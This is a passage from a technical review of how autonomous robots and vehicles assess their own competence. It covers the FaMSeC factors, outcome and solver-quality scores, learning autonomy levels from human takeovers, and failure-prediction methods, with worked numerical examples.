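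Even good fixed rules need updating when conditions change. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that Waymo's self-driving taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars sent requests at once that replies were delayed, and stationary taxis added to the traffic jams. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explained that the company had introduced the checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time more cars were sending requests at the same time, which no car could detect from its own junction. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed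 more decisively.

Many outdated rules fail less visibly than taxis blocking a city's streets. In Cao and colleagues' experiments on AI-written programs, 169 failures raised no alarm. Codex repaired 161 of them without being told what had changed, but only after the researchers called it back, and the programs would have kept failing if they hadn't.

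## Confidence computed from a system's own planning

In the mid-2010s, several researchers began computing confidence values from the predictions that planning software makes anyway.

Kuter and Miller (2015) worked with planners that divide a task into ever smaller subtasks. Their method searches for events that would defeat a plan and checks whether the planner could repair the plan after each one. A route with two usable bridges would get more confidence than a route that depends on one. Israelsen and colleagues noted in 2018 that the method relies on fixed knowledge of the task and its surroundings, so it works only where people understand both well.

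Sweet and colleagues (2016) combined the probability of success with its sensitivity to uncertain data. Suppose two trucks each have an 80 percent chance of arriving, given the best estimate of the gang's speed. If the gang is 10 percent faster than estimated, the chance falls to 78 percent for the first truck and 50 percent for the second. The second truck deserves less confidence because its chance of arriving depends more on that estimate. Israelsen and colleagues see their work as continuing both lines of research, but they think the earlier methods lack separate measures for the different sources of doubt and explicit standards to compare those measures with.

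### The five factors of FaMSeC

The Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) framework goes back to a 2016 master's thesis by Matthew Aitken at the University of Colorado Boulder. It splits confidence into five factors, each covering a different part of the decision process.

| Factor | Question | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Are the likely results good enough? | Worked-out formulas |
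| Solver quality | Does the planner find good enough policies for this task? | Worked-out formula |
| Model validity | Does the model match what happens in reality? | Statistical tests for some kinds of model |
| Alignment with user intent | Did the system turn the user's wishes into the right task? | Mostly ideas |
| Past experience | What do earlier runs suggest, including those of other systems? | Mostly ideas |

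Separate factors are useful because they call for different remedies. If the mapped area is itself dangerous, the dispatcher should cancel the run. If the planner has had too little time to find a good route, another minute of computing may be enough.

Raising one factor can also lower another. Dividing the roads into shorter stretches and the morning into shorter steps usually makes the model more realistic, which raises model validity. But it also gives the planner more possibilities to search, so solver quality falls unless the truck gets more computing power.

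### Outcome assessment

The calculation starts with a minimum acceptable result, z*, which is the competency standard in the form of a number. The result z can be the total reward or anything else that a simulation can record, such as the minutes to spare on arrival, provided that higher values are better. The truck's computer then simulates the run many times. In each simulated run, the policy chooses the truck's actions and the model draws the random events, such as the gang's next turn. Two averages summarise the results:

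U = average of (z − z*), counting runs below z* as 0

L = average of (z* − z), counting runs above z* as 0

U is the average excess over the standard and L is the average shortfall. The ratio U/L can take any value from zero to infinity, which makes it awkward to read, so a last step maps it to a scale from −1 to 1:

score = (U − L)/(U + L)

If a task has two equally likely results, −5 and 25, and z* is 0, the excess is 25 half the time and the shortfall is 5 half the time. This gives U = 12.5 and L = 2.5, so the ratio is 5 and the score is 10/15, or 2/3.

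A little algebra shows what this score measures. U − L is the average result minus z*, and U + L is the average distance from z* in either direction. Therefore

score = (average result − z*)/(average distance from z*)

The score is positive exactly when the average result beats the standard. The truck that arrives one step inside its limit in nine runs out of ten but loses heavily in the tenth has U = 90 and L = 140, so its score is −50/230 ≈ −0.22.

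Israelsen and colleagues use a separate outcome score because the average result, which the planner already computes to choose its actions, hides the spread of possible results. A policy that always earns 10 and a policy that earns −5 or 25 with equal chances have the same average, but their outcome scores are 1 and 0.67. They considered a more elaborate measure based on cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people judge uncertain results, in which losses weigh more than equal gains. That measure would require estimating each user's own weights, so they used the simpler ratio, which comes from investment portfolio analysis and compares possible gains and losses around a target.

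The simpler ratio doesn't fully meet one of their requirements, that a policy with a higher expected reward should ideally get a higher score. If the 25 in the example becomes 35, the average rises to 15, but the score rises only to 0.75, while the policy that always earns 10 still scores 1. A cautious dispatcher may well prefer that policy, but the score then reflects a preference for safety that the planner's rewards don't include.

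Designers also choose how steep the scale is by setting k, the power to which the full formula raises U and L before the last step. For the same predictions, the −5 or 25 example scores 0.38 with k = ½, 0.67 with k = 1, and 0.92 with k = 2.

Scores at the ends of the scale also need careful interpretation. When no simulated run falls short of the standard, L is zero and the score is exactly 1, however far the runs exceed the standard. With few simulations, this can happen by luck. A truck with a 10 percent chance of capture on each run would complete 25 simulated runs with no captures about 7 percent of the time. If all those runs also arrived quickly enough to meet the standard, the dispatcher would see a perfect score.

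### The same formula on different maps

Israelsen and colleagues calculated the outcome score for the delivery truck on three road networks. The score changed from one network to the next without anyone rewriting a rule. An invented example with the truck's usual rewards shows how this happens. On each of three maps, the truck either arrives after the number of steps shown or is caught after four steps, which gives a total reward of −1,400.

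| Map | Steps to arrive | Total reward on arrival | Chance of capture | Score, ten steps allowed (z* = 0) | Score, fifteen steps allowed (z* = −500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 6 | 400 | 5% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Grid with one blocked road | 8 | 200 | 15% | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Long detour | 12 | −200 | 30% | −1 | −0.13 |

If all three maps have eighteen junctions, a designer's rule that assigns 0.9 to every map with fewer than twenty junctions gives them the same score. The computed score differs between them because the simulation runs on the actual roads. It also changes when the user relaxes the deadline, even though the map and the truck's policy stay the same. On the long detour, no run could meet the ten-step limit. With fifteen steps allowed, 70 percent of runs meet the standard, but the score stays slightly negative because a capture falls so far below the standard.

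### Counting outcomes instead of rewards

Reward totals are hard for a dispatcher to interpret, and designers adjust rewards until a system behaves well, so the numbers may not reflect how much the user cares about each result. *Generalized outcome assessment* avoids this by sorting simulated results into ranked classes that the user understands, such as the number of deliveries completed or the percentage of battery left. If z is now the rank of a class and P(z) is the share of simulated runs in that class, the two averages become

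U = sum of (z − z* + 1) × P(z) over classes at or above z*

L = sum of (z* − z) × P(z) over classes below z*

With the extra 1, a run that exactly meets the standard counts favourably. The score is again (U − L)/(U + L).

Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, tried this on a simulated uncrewed aircraft with a wingspan of 2.6 metres. The aircraft had 60 seconds to visit up to six targets. A pass within 25 metres counted as a visit. A neural network learned to predict the aircraft's motion from 40,000 simulated one-minute flights with random control movements, which replaced a hand-written table of transition probabilities. Each second, the planner used this network to compare possible sequences of control movements, carried out the first movement of the best sequence and planned again. The planner's rewards favoured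 visiting targets, saving battery and staying off the ground.

The software simulated 25 flights in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second. In calm air, the aircraft almost always visited three targets and finished with 52 percent of its battery on average. In the wind it averaged 2.5 targets, with results ranging from none to four, and finished with 27 percent. The scores led to these answers to a supervisor's possible questions:

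| Question | Calm air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least 40 percent of the battery remain? | Very good | Very bad |
| Will it reach the first target within 20 seconds? | Very good | Very good |
| Will it visit at least three targets? | Very good | Even chance |
| Will it visit at least four targets? | Very bad | Very bad |

The answers for targets in the wind are easy to reproduce. One set of 25 flights that fits the reported average and spread has one flight with no targets, three with one, seven with two, ten with three and four with four. For a standard of three targets, the ten flights that just meet it count 1 each and the four that beat it count 2 each, so U = 18/25. The flights below the standard count by the number of targets they fall short, so L = (3 + 6 + 7)/25 = 16/25. The score is 2/34, or 0.06, which is close to even. For a standard of four targets, U = 4/25 and L = 37/25,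 and the score falls to −0.80.

A designer's rule with one row for calm air and one for wind would have given the right answers here. But it would need a column for every question, even if a supervisor only changed the battery level from 40 percent to 50. After simulating the 25 flights, the software can compute the answer to any such question in about half a millisecond.

The answers also show that wind affects some outcomes more than others. The average time to the first target was 17 seconds in calm air and 16 in wind, possibly because the wind sometimes pushed the aircraft toward the target, but the spread doubled from 4 seconds to 8. A single rating for "windy" would not distinguish a goal the wind barely affects from one it makes unreachable.

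This evidence is still modest. The simulated missions had only two constant winds and lasted a minute, whereas similar small military aircraft can fly for over an hour. The 25 flights also came from the simulator that stood in for the real world. The results therefore show that the score responds sensibly to a wind that the simulator includes, but they do not show how accurate it would be for an aircraft in real gusts.

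The verbal labels can also mislead. Conlon and colleagues use "very good" for scores above 0.5 and describe it as high certainty of achieving the outcome. The task with equal chances of −5 and 25 scores 0.67, so it would be labeled "very good" even though half its runs fail. The truck that arrives in time nine times in ten would be labeled "bad". A supervisor who reads the label as a probability of success could approve the wrong run.

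One way around this is to use only two classes, failure and success. If P is the share of simulated runs that succeed, then U = P, L = 1 − P and the score is 2P − 1. A score of 0.8 means a 90 percent chance of success, which testers can compare with real results using the Brier score. This version no longer shows the supervisor how bad the failures are, so a careful display would give both figures. Guyer and Dietterich directly estimate the chance that the total reward will fall within a range the user sets. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that adjusts predictions in the light of past results.

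### Reassessment during a task

A score computed before departure can go out of date when debris blocks a road or the gang turns up somewhere unexpected. Repeating the simulations every second would keep it current, but often there isn't time. The 25 simulated flights for a 60-second mission took about 47 seconds on a laptop.

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, study robots that can shift between full autonomy and full human control during a task. They want the robot's competence to determine how much autonomy it gets, which requires an assessment that is updated as conditions change. Their algorithm repeats the outcome assessment only when the robot's observations no longer fit its predictions.

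A surprise index can trigger a new round of simulations. It adds up the model's probabilities for every observation no more likely than the one that occurred, so a low value means a surprising event. Suppose the truck's model gives the gang a 70 percent chance of riding straight on at a junction, a 25 percent chance of turning off and a 5 percent chance of doubling back. The index is 1 for riding straight on, 0.3 for turning off and 0.05 for doubling back. With a threshold of 0.1, only doubling back triggers new simulations.

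Israelsen and colleagues describe this use of the index for the truck, with the movements of truck and gang as the observations. The choice of trigger matters a lot. Even if the model is correct, the gang will double back at least once in 20 junctions about 64 percent of the time, so most long runs would set off a needless reassessment. A trigger of 0.01 would avoid these, but it would never fire in this example, because even the rarest event in the model has an index of 0.05. The trigger is a rule written by the designer that determines when the system assesses itself.

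A new assessment also has to correct whatever caused the surprise. Fresh simulations from the gang's new position will correct the score if the gang has just made an unlikely move. But if the gang has changed its habits, simulations with the old model will repeat the earlier errors, even though they start from the right position.

A ground robot can stop while it reassesses itself, as Conlon and colleagues point out, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. McGinley has proposed saving time by adapting simulated runs from earlier assessments instead of starting again. The method hasn't yet had a real test in flight, and a sudden change in the weather could make the earlier runs useless.

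### Solver quality

Outcome assessment takes the planner's policy as given. Solver quality measures how good that policy is by comparing it with a stronger planner's policy.

Israelsen and colleagues compare the truck's planner with a "trusted" reference planner, which may need far more time or computing power than the truck has on board. The best possible policy would be the ideal reference, but if the truck could compute that policy, it would use it. The method simulates both planners' policies and compares the resulting distributions of total reward. Comparing the planners' choices one by one doesn't work well, because one planner may choose an action for every possible position of truck and gang, while another chooses only for positions it can reach from the start.

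It takes three quantities. The sign is positive if the candidate planner's average reward is higher than the reference planner's. The relative gap is the size of the difference between the averages, divided by the range of rewards that the reference planner earns over many tasks. Finally, the Hellinger distance H measures how little the two distributions overlap, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For bell-shaped distributions with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂,

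H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

These combine into

q = sign × √(relative gap) × H

solver quality = 2/(1 + e^(−5q))

A value of 1 means the candidate matches the reference. Values near 0 mean it is much worse, and values near 2 mean it is much better.

Suppose the reference planner averages 400 points and the candidate averages 0, both with a standard deviation of 200, and rewards across many tasks span 4,000 points. Then H = 0.63, the relative gap is 0.1, q = −0.20 and solver quality is 0.54. If rewards spanned 40,000 points, solver quality would be 0.84 because the same gap would be a smaller share of the range. Using the range prevents a tiny difference between two very consistent planners from changing the score much, but it also makes the score depend on which tasks the designers included.

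The published formulas differ from this one in ways that look like misprints. Both the 2018 and the 2024 papers divide q by 5 instead of multiplying. Both also state that the score should level off when q is around 1 or −1, but with division, a q of −1 would give a score of 0.90, far from the bottom of the scale. A score of 0.37, which appears in their results, would need a gap between the planners about 55 times the range of rewards. The 2024 paper also subtracts the averages in the opposite order, which would give better planners lower scores. The order used by Israelsen and colleagues in 2018 fits the results in both papers. Anyone who builds a system from the printed equations should check the order first, since reversing it would make the system report high confidence when it should report low confidence.

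Some choices in the formula are largely matters of judgement. The 2018 paper uses a square root on the relative gap because it "gives results that 'make sense'", and leaves a better choice to future studies with users. The bell-shaped approximation is also rough for the truck, because its results tend to form separate clusters for arrivals and captures.

To estimate the reference planner's results for a new map without running it there, Israelsen and colleagues ran it in advance on 341 randomly generated road networks and trained two neural networks on the results. One predicts the average reward and the other its uncertainty. The idea comes from research on predicting how long an algorithm will take on a problem it hasn't yet tried. On the road, the truck simulates only its own policy and compares the results with the prediction.

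### Search depth on two road networks

Solver quality is the clearest example of a fixed rule going wrong. The truck's planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves from the current position and favours those that turn out well. The search depth setting controls how many moves it looks ahead. A designer might reasonably test several depths, find one that works and approve it for general use.

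Israelsen and colleagues tested different search depths on two networks, one with 13 junctions and one with 45. In both, the truck moved to its chosen junction only 70 percent of the time. The reference planner searched to a depth of 9 on the small network and 25 on the large one. For these tests, they simulated the reference planner directly instead of predicting its results.

| Search depth | Solver quality, 13 junctions | Solver quality, 45 junctions |
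|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.43 |
| 16 | not tested | 0.62 |
| 22 | not tested | 0.91 |
| 25 | not tested | 1.00 |
| 28 | not tested | 1.08 |

On the small network, every depth from 6 to 10 matched the reference almost exactly, so a rule that approved any depth of 6 or more would have looked safe. On the large network, the same rule would have approved depths 7 and 10, which scored 0.37 and 0.43.

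On the large network, a planner that looked only one move ahead did better than planners at every tested depth from 4 to 19. The suggested explanation is that a planner with moderate foresight can predict capture but can't find a way to avoid it, so the truck hesitates and loses points for every step it spends on the road, while a planner with almost no foresight keeps driving. A rule that treats deeper planning as better would therefore also fail.

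The two tests also differed in their planner settings. On the large network, the planner ran 1,000 simulations to choose a move instead of 100, and it gave more weight to distant rewards and to untried moves. The extra simulations should have helped, so the poor scores at depths 7 and 10 are more striking. But because the settings changed too, the experiment can't show how much of the change comes from the network alone.

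A better fixed rule may still be possible. A rule requiring a search depth of at least half the number of junctions would have allowed depths 7 to 10 on the small network and 25 and 28 on the large one, all of which were good. But two networks are too few to establish such a rule, and a designer who had seen only the small network would have had no reason to consider it. The computed score can be used without a theory of how depth and map size interact, but it requires a reference planner that works on both maps.

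Further tests used the predictions from the 341 networks and varied how reliably the truck reached its chosen junction. When it did so 75 percent of the time, a planner with a depth of 3 was slightly worse than the reference, which searched to depth 8, and one with a depth of 1 was much worse. At 25 percent, the depth-3 planner was slightly better than the reference, and the depth-1 planner was only moderately worse. Planning far ahead helps less when the truck rarely reaches its chosen junction. The predictions can therefore show designers, before the truck leaves the depot, which settings are worth adjusting for which conditions.

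### When the planner or the model is poor

Solver quality is relative, so a score of 1 means only that a planner performs as well as its reference. The candidate that scored 1.08 at depth 28 did better than its reference. If the reference is poor, a truck could score 1 and still lose most of its doughnuts. In 2018, Israelsen and colleagues allowed that the reference could be "abysmal" and expected it to do badly on some unfamiliar maps.

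Outcome assessment depends on solver quality. On one of their three maps, Israelsen and colleagues compared a finished policy with one from a planner that had stopped before reaching a good solution. With the unfinished policy, every simulated run ended below zero and the outcome score was −1. This forecast was correct for a truck following that policy, but a dispatcher who saw only the −1 might blame the map and cancel a delivery that needed only more planning time. Solver quality does not depend on outcome assessment, since it can be accurate even on a map where the outcome score is terrible.

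A poor model is worse because it can make both scores misleading. Suppose the truck's model underestimates the gang's speed, so it predicts capture in 5 percent of runs on the open grid when the true figure is 40 percent. The computed outcome score is 0.69, but the true figure gives U = 240, L = 560 and a score of −0.40. Solver quality doesn't reveal the error either if the reference planner uses the same model, because both planners are then solving the same wrong problem.

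Model validity should catch this. For a model with known transition probabilities, assessing validity is a standard statistical problem of working out how likely the recorded events would be if the model were right. Several tests exist for cases where the system can observe every state, but they need records, so the truck can't use them before its first delivery on a new network. A simulator or neural network, such as the aircraft's model, may have no explicit probabilities to test. Israelsen and colleagues regard finding suitable tests for such models as an open problem. They suggest that checking basic properties, such as whether the model allows the truck to escape from certain places, could help before any records exist.

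Alignment with user intent depends on correctness, which is whether the rewards reflect the user's preferences, and coverage, which is whether the model includes everything the user cares about. The truck could partly check correctness with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from a person's choices. Coverage is incomplete if, for example, a bakery owner cares about broken doughnuts but the model has no variable for bumps in the road, because no choice of rewards can then express that preference. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can measure coverage, and only speculate that formal verification or language models might help.

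Past experience is the broadest and least defined factor. Lessons from one truck could apply to other trucks and other tasks. For example, high fuel prices might lead the gang to give up a chase after a few streets, or to wait in ambush near places that are hard to escape from. The designers may not have known this, but another delivery company's trucks could have discovered it. No one has yet worked out how much weight the truck should give their experience compared with its own simulations.

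Nobody has settled how to combine the factors into one figure. Israelsen and colleagues mention reporting them side by side or taking the lowest. Taking the lowest stops a high outcome score from hiding an unreliable model, as it could in an average. But the existing formulas use different scales. An outcome score of 1 is the highest possible, while a solver quality of 1 means only that the solver matches the reference. Someone would first have to decide which values on the two scales are equally worrying.

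### Computing cost and the need for a model

The time needed for outcome assessment grows with the number of simulated runs multiplied by the number of steps in each. The aircraft's 25 flights of 60 one-second steps came to 1,500 steps, and simulating them took almost all of the 47 seconds. A ten-minute mission would need ten times as many steps for the same number of flights. Tasks with very varied results also need more runs, so the assessment takes longest for the tasks where a supervisor has most reason to want it.

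Solver quality requires a lot of computation in advance, because designers have to run the slow reference planner on hundreds of maps and train a predictor on the results. With a basic form of Gaussian process regression, a common statistical technique for such predictions, doubling the number of training runs makes fitting take about eight times as much computation. For a neural network of a given size, the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of runs. Once the truck is in use, one batch of simulated runs can supply both scores, since both start from the distribution of total rewards. Israelsen and colleagues expect that simulating a policy will usually take less time than finding it.

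Both methods also need a model for simulating the task. This can be an explicit Markov decision process, a simulator or a network trained on past flights. The planner can be of almost any type. For example, researchers have applied outcome assessment to mobile-robot route planners that don't use a Markov decision process. Some learning systems, though, acquire a policy directly by trial and error and never build a model of what their actions will do. They can't simulate how the task might end unless someone builds a simulator for them.

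## Confidence learned from experience and human feedback

A robot that can't simulate its task can still use earlier attempts to learn where it tends to do well. Israelsen and colleagues' framework includes this evidence in its past-experience factor, which is still mostly a set of ideas. Other researchers have built working versions, which differ mainly in how the robot finds out that something went wrong.

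| Method | Input | Training signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence-aware system | The situation, the planned action and the level of autonomy | A person's approvals, refusals and takeovers | The level of autonomy to use |
| Assumption-alignment tracking | Results of checks on the robot's assumptions | How long earlier runs took compared with the plan | The probability of finishing in time |
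| Introspective perception | Camera images | Earlier errors by the vision system | The chance that vision will fail, or which parts of an image to rely on |

### Approvals, refusals and takeovers

*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a self-driving car stuck behind a parked truck. To pass, the car has to enter the oncoming lane, which it can't see from where it is. It can wait, edge out for a better view, or go.

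Designers give the car several levels of autonomy. With no autonomy, a person drives. With verified autonomy, the car asks for approval before each manoeuvre. With supervised autonomy, it acts while a person stands ready to take over, and with unsupervised autonomy, nobody has to watch. Designers also decide which levels the car may initially use in each situation. Some limits are permanent, such as a legal ban on autonomous driving near schools, while others can change as the car gains experience.

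The car plans with a Markov decision process much like the delivery truck's, except that it minimises costs and attaches a level of autonomy to every action. Its plan might be "edge out, supervised". To work out where this will lead, it needs the probability p that the person will take over:

P(next state) = (1 − p) × P(next state if the car acts) + p × P(next state if the person acts)

With verified autonomy, the car instead needs the probability that the person will approve an action, because it stays where it is if the person refuses. It starts by treating all responses as equally likely. It then uses each real response to train a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose votes predict how the person will respond to a given action in a given situation.

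The costs determine what the car does with these probabilities. In one simulation, having the person drive cost 10, having them supervise cost 1, and a takeover added another 10. Ignoring the cost of the journey itself, a supervised manoeuvre costs 1 + 10p on average, where p is the probability of a takeover, so the car should attempt it whenever p is below 0.9. If a takeover cost 100, the limit would be 0.09. A designer can therefore make the car much more cautious by raising the takeover cost, without changing anything the car has learned.

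The car can also ask for more autonomy, one level at a time, but it needs the person's permission before using a new level. If the person accepts all the starting levels, the car will never use a level the person would forbid. This protects the person's authority but doesn't prevent accidents at levels the person was wrong to allow.

Basich and colleagues define competence as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, given full knowledge of how the person responds. On this definition, a nervous passenger can make a car less competent without affecting how well it drives. The advantage is that the car can learn limits from the passenger without identifying their cause. For example, a passenger may see black ice that the car's sensors can't detect, and the car can learn to hand over control on such mornings.

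### Convergence and experiments

Basich and colleagues prove that the car's estimates approach the person's true response probabilities, until one more response has almost no expected value. They also prove that the car will eventually use the best level in every situation. The proofs assume that:

- feedback keeps arriving for every combination of situation and action;
- the person's responses are independent and their probabilities don't change;
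- the car can reach the best level from its starting levels through steps that the person permits.

The model also assumes that the car always identifies its situation correctly. Even if all these assumptions hold, the theorems don't establish how many journeys the learning will take.

Basich and colleagues simulated drives around Amherst, Massachusetts, with software standing in for the passengers. The software followed fixed rules, such as taking over whenever the car tried to overtake on a single-lane road, but sometimes gave a random response instead. Three simulated passengers followed their rules 80, 90 and 100 percent of the time, and a fourth started at 60 percent and improved. With all four, the car learned the right level of autonomy for every situation it could reach, although the 80 percent passenger had to give about twice as many responses as the more consistent ones.

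On one route, fewer than 40 responses made the car's journeys much more efficient than those of a car that always drove under supervision. The car also changed its routes to avoid places where it would need a lot of help, such as the town centre and the university campus. In a separate simulation of the parked-truck problem, it needed just over 100 takeovers to learn the right level for every situation it could reach.

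These tests show that the car can learn a passenger's simple rules. The best level under those rules was always either full autonomy or none, so the tests couldn't show whether the car would recognise a situation that called for supervision. The simulation, rather than a human, gave permission for new levels. It allowed unsupervised driving once the likelihood of a takeover fell below 15 percent, or 5 percent for the parked truck.

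Data from a real prototype suggest that human drivers are harder to predict. Basich and colleagues correlated 11 features recorded by the car with three kinds of response from each of two safety drivers. Only two of the 66 correlations were stronger than 0.4. One feature correlated positively with a certain response from one driver (0.27) and negatively with the same response from the other (−0.20). A car that had learned from the first driver would therefore have to relearn part of its competence with the second.

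### Adding features to separate similar situations

Weak correlations can mean that the car's model leaves out something the driver cares about. Suppose a driver takes over in 90 percent of cases when the car waits with traffic behind it, but in 10 percent when the road behind is empty. If half the waits involve traffic behind the car and the model ignores it, takeovers occur in 50 percent of waits, apparently at random. Splitting the waits by whether there is traffic behind the car gives accurate predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, and removes a grouping loss of 0.4² = 0.16.

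The car can find such splits itself. It looks for situations where it has plenty of data but can't predict any response with high probability. It then searches the features that it records but doesn't yet use for planning, such as the weather, the time of day and the traffic behind it. For each promising feature or set of features, it trains a new predictor and tests it on held-out responses. It adds the best candidate to its model only if the predictions improve by a set amount. If designers included every feature from the start, planning would soon become impractical, because each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of situations.

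Basich and colleagues tested this with simulated passengers who were cautious in bad weather, embarrassed about holding up traffic, or in a rush. In the Amherst simulation, the car learned to choose the right level in every situation it visited, and it added only features the passengers used. In the parked-truck simulation, it did so in all or nearly all visited situations after fewer than 50 responses. Without the extra features, it handed over control in many situations where the passenger would have let it drive.

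Some of these takeovers were unrelated to the car's ability. The passenger took over while the car was waiting safely because they were embarrassed about holding up the drivers behind. The car correctly predicted this, but an engineer who treated its learned competence as a safety record would wrongly conclude that it handled waiting badly.

### Assumption-alignment tracking

In *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022) use the robot's own running times as the training signal, so nobody has to judge its actions. Their simulated robot had to reach its charger within a time limit, guided by an overhead camera. They listed the assumptions behind its software, for example that the camera image is up to date, the charger is visible and the wheels drive straight. They wrote a check for nearly every one.

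A failed check doesn't automatically lower the robot's confidence. The robot looks for earlier moments with a similar pattern of passed and failed checks, and uses the length of those runs to correct its own estimate:

predicted total time = η × (time so far + planned time remaining)

For each recorded moment in an earlier run, the multiplier η is the total time the run took divided by the total the robot expected at that moment. The robot takes η from the 15 recorded moments most similar to the current one and gives the closest matches more weight. Suppose it uses only three, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and multipliers of 1.1, 1.4 and 2. If 60 seconds have passed and the planner expects another 100, the uncorrected total is 160 seconds and the predicted totals are 176, 224 and 320. With a limit of 240 seconds, only the first two totals are short enough, so the probability of success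 is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If a broken assumption did no harm in the past, the multipliers from those moments are close to 1 and it barely affects the result.

Gautam and colleagues varied the camera's noise and distortion and the robot's speed and steering. They trained the predictor on two mazes and tested it on two others, with 41 runs in each. Their baseline predictor used only the robot's average speed and the share of the distance it had covered. Early in a run, the checks were much better than the baseline at telling successes from failures. The baseline improved as the run went on, and combining the two worked best overall.

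Cao and colleagues at Brigham Young University (not the group that tested AI-written programs) changed the formula so that η multiplies only the remaining time. They tried the method on a real robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks in five minutes. In a later paper, Cao and colleagues measured the method's accuracy with a ranking score and a calibration error. The ranking score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates, after sorting the predictions into ten ranges.

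| Predictor | Ranking, simulated robot | Calibration error, simulated robot | Ranking, arm | Calibration error, arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| Original with more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Original with Platt calibration | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
| Original with isotonic regression | 0.918 | 1.3% | 0.774 | 3.1% |

The original predictor's probabilities for the arm were off by 24 percentage points on average, so a supervisor couldn't have relied on the stated numbers. Platt calibration and isotonic regression correct this by fitting a curve from the predicted probabilities to the actual results. These corrections generally leave cases ranked in the same order, so improving the ranking takes more data or better checks.

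Cao and colleagues also trained another model to judge whether each of the original predictions was right. Its inputs are how unfamiliar the pattern of checks is, how confident the original prediction was, how much of the predicted time has passed and how much of the task is done. Its ranking scores were 0.939 for the simulated robot and 0.948 for the arm. These scores measure how well it separates right predictions from wrong ones, so they don't show that it predicts success better than the models in the table. It could still help a supervisor decide when to ignore the robot's forecast.

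### When conditions change during a run

The checks react quickly to familiar problems. When Cao and colleagues made the simulated robot's camera noisy after 60 seconds, the predictor that used only checks lowered its forecast immediately, while the one that used only progress took much longer because the robot had done well until then.

The checks did badly with a problem outside their training data. In the training runs, the robot's steering bias stayed between −2 and 2. When Cao and colleagues set it to −4.5, the robot drove in circles. It detected that its assumptions no longer held, but kept predicting success for some time because its training data included no runs with such a large steering bias.

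In another test, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The check for unexpected movement didn't work properly, so the predictor that used only checks still predicted success. Within 30 to 40 seconds, the measures of progress showed that the arm wasn't getting closer to completing its task. These measures are also easy to write, and they cover assumptions that nobody listed.

Writing the checks takes a lot of work. Gautam and colleagues needed about 1,100 lines of code to make the simulated robot drive and more than 2,700 to make it assess itself. The sensor checks alone worked nearly as well as the full set, but the team learned this only after writing all the checks, and a different robot might need different ones.

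### Introspective perception

In introspective perception, a separate model learns to predict when a robot's vision system will make mistakes. The model is trained on images labelled by whether the vision system handled them correctly. The labels can come from a more accurate sensor, such as a laser scanner that the robot carries only during training.

Daftry and colleagues developed such a model in 2016 for small drones flying outdoors. As Cao and colleagues describe it, a neural network detects patterns within and between successive images, and a simple classifier then estimates how likely the images are to cause a failure. The model works separately from the vision system, so engineers can add it without rebuilding the software that flies the drone.

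Knowing which parts of an image are unreliable can also help a robot avoid failures. *Competence and Trust for Human-Autonomy Teams* (2023), an account of a talk by Basich, describes a system by Rabiee and Biswas for robots that build a map while working out their position on it. These robots track small visual features, such as the corners of a window. A neural network predicts how reliable each part of the image is, and the robot takes more features from the reliable parts. For example, it might ignore reflections in a puddle and track features on a brick wall. In tests on difficult recordings from a real robot, this increased the average distance between tracking failures by more than 70 percent.

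Gu and colleagues applied a similar idea to vision-language-action models in *SAFE* (2025). Their detector uses the model's internal activity instead of the raw images and gives a single score for how likely the task is to fail. They trained it on successful and failed runs, and it detected failures on unseen tasks better than the other methods they tried. Designers may therefore not need to collect new failures for every task.

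However, a vision failure is not the same as a task failure. The doughnut truck may be able to keep going after losing its position in a tunnel, and it can drive into the gang even when it sees perfectly. Rabiee and colleagues have partly connected the two in later work, which, according to Basich and colleagues, predicts the probabilities of different kinds of failure for use in planning a robot's path.

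### The cost of learning from failures

All these methods need examples of things going wrong. Cao and colleagues altered the camera settings in 20 of the arm's 30 training runs, and many of these changes made it miss or misidentify blocks. Such errors do little harm when the worst outcome is a badly arranged table, but nobody would crash 15 aircraft to give a predictor 15 similar cases. Simulated crashes cost almost nothing, but they include only the kinds of failure the simulator's designers thought of.

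Cao and colleagues have also worked on detecting anomalies using only data from safe experiments. Such a system can recognise unusual situations, but it has no evidence of how much harm they will do. Takeovers also avoid damage, since a driver can brake before the car hits anything. The car then learns from the driver's judgement of what would have happened, which may be wrong.

Rare problems take a long time to learn. If a person watches a car attempt a manoeuvre 19 times without taking over, the car can be about 95 percent confident that the takeover rate is below 15 percent. It needs 59 such attempts to be equally confident that the rate is below 5 percent, and nearly 3,000 to be confident that it is below 1 in 1,000. The attempts must all be in the same kind of situation, so each feature the car adds to distinguish situations slows its learning, just as splitting a designer's table leaves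 less data for each entry.

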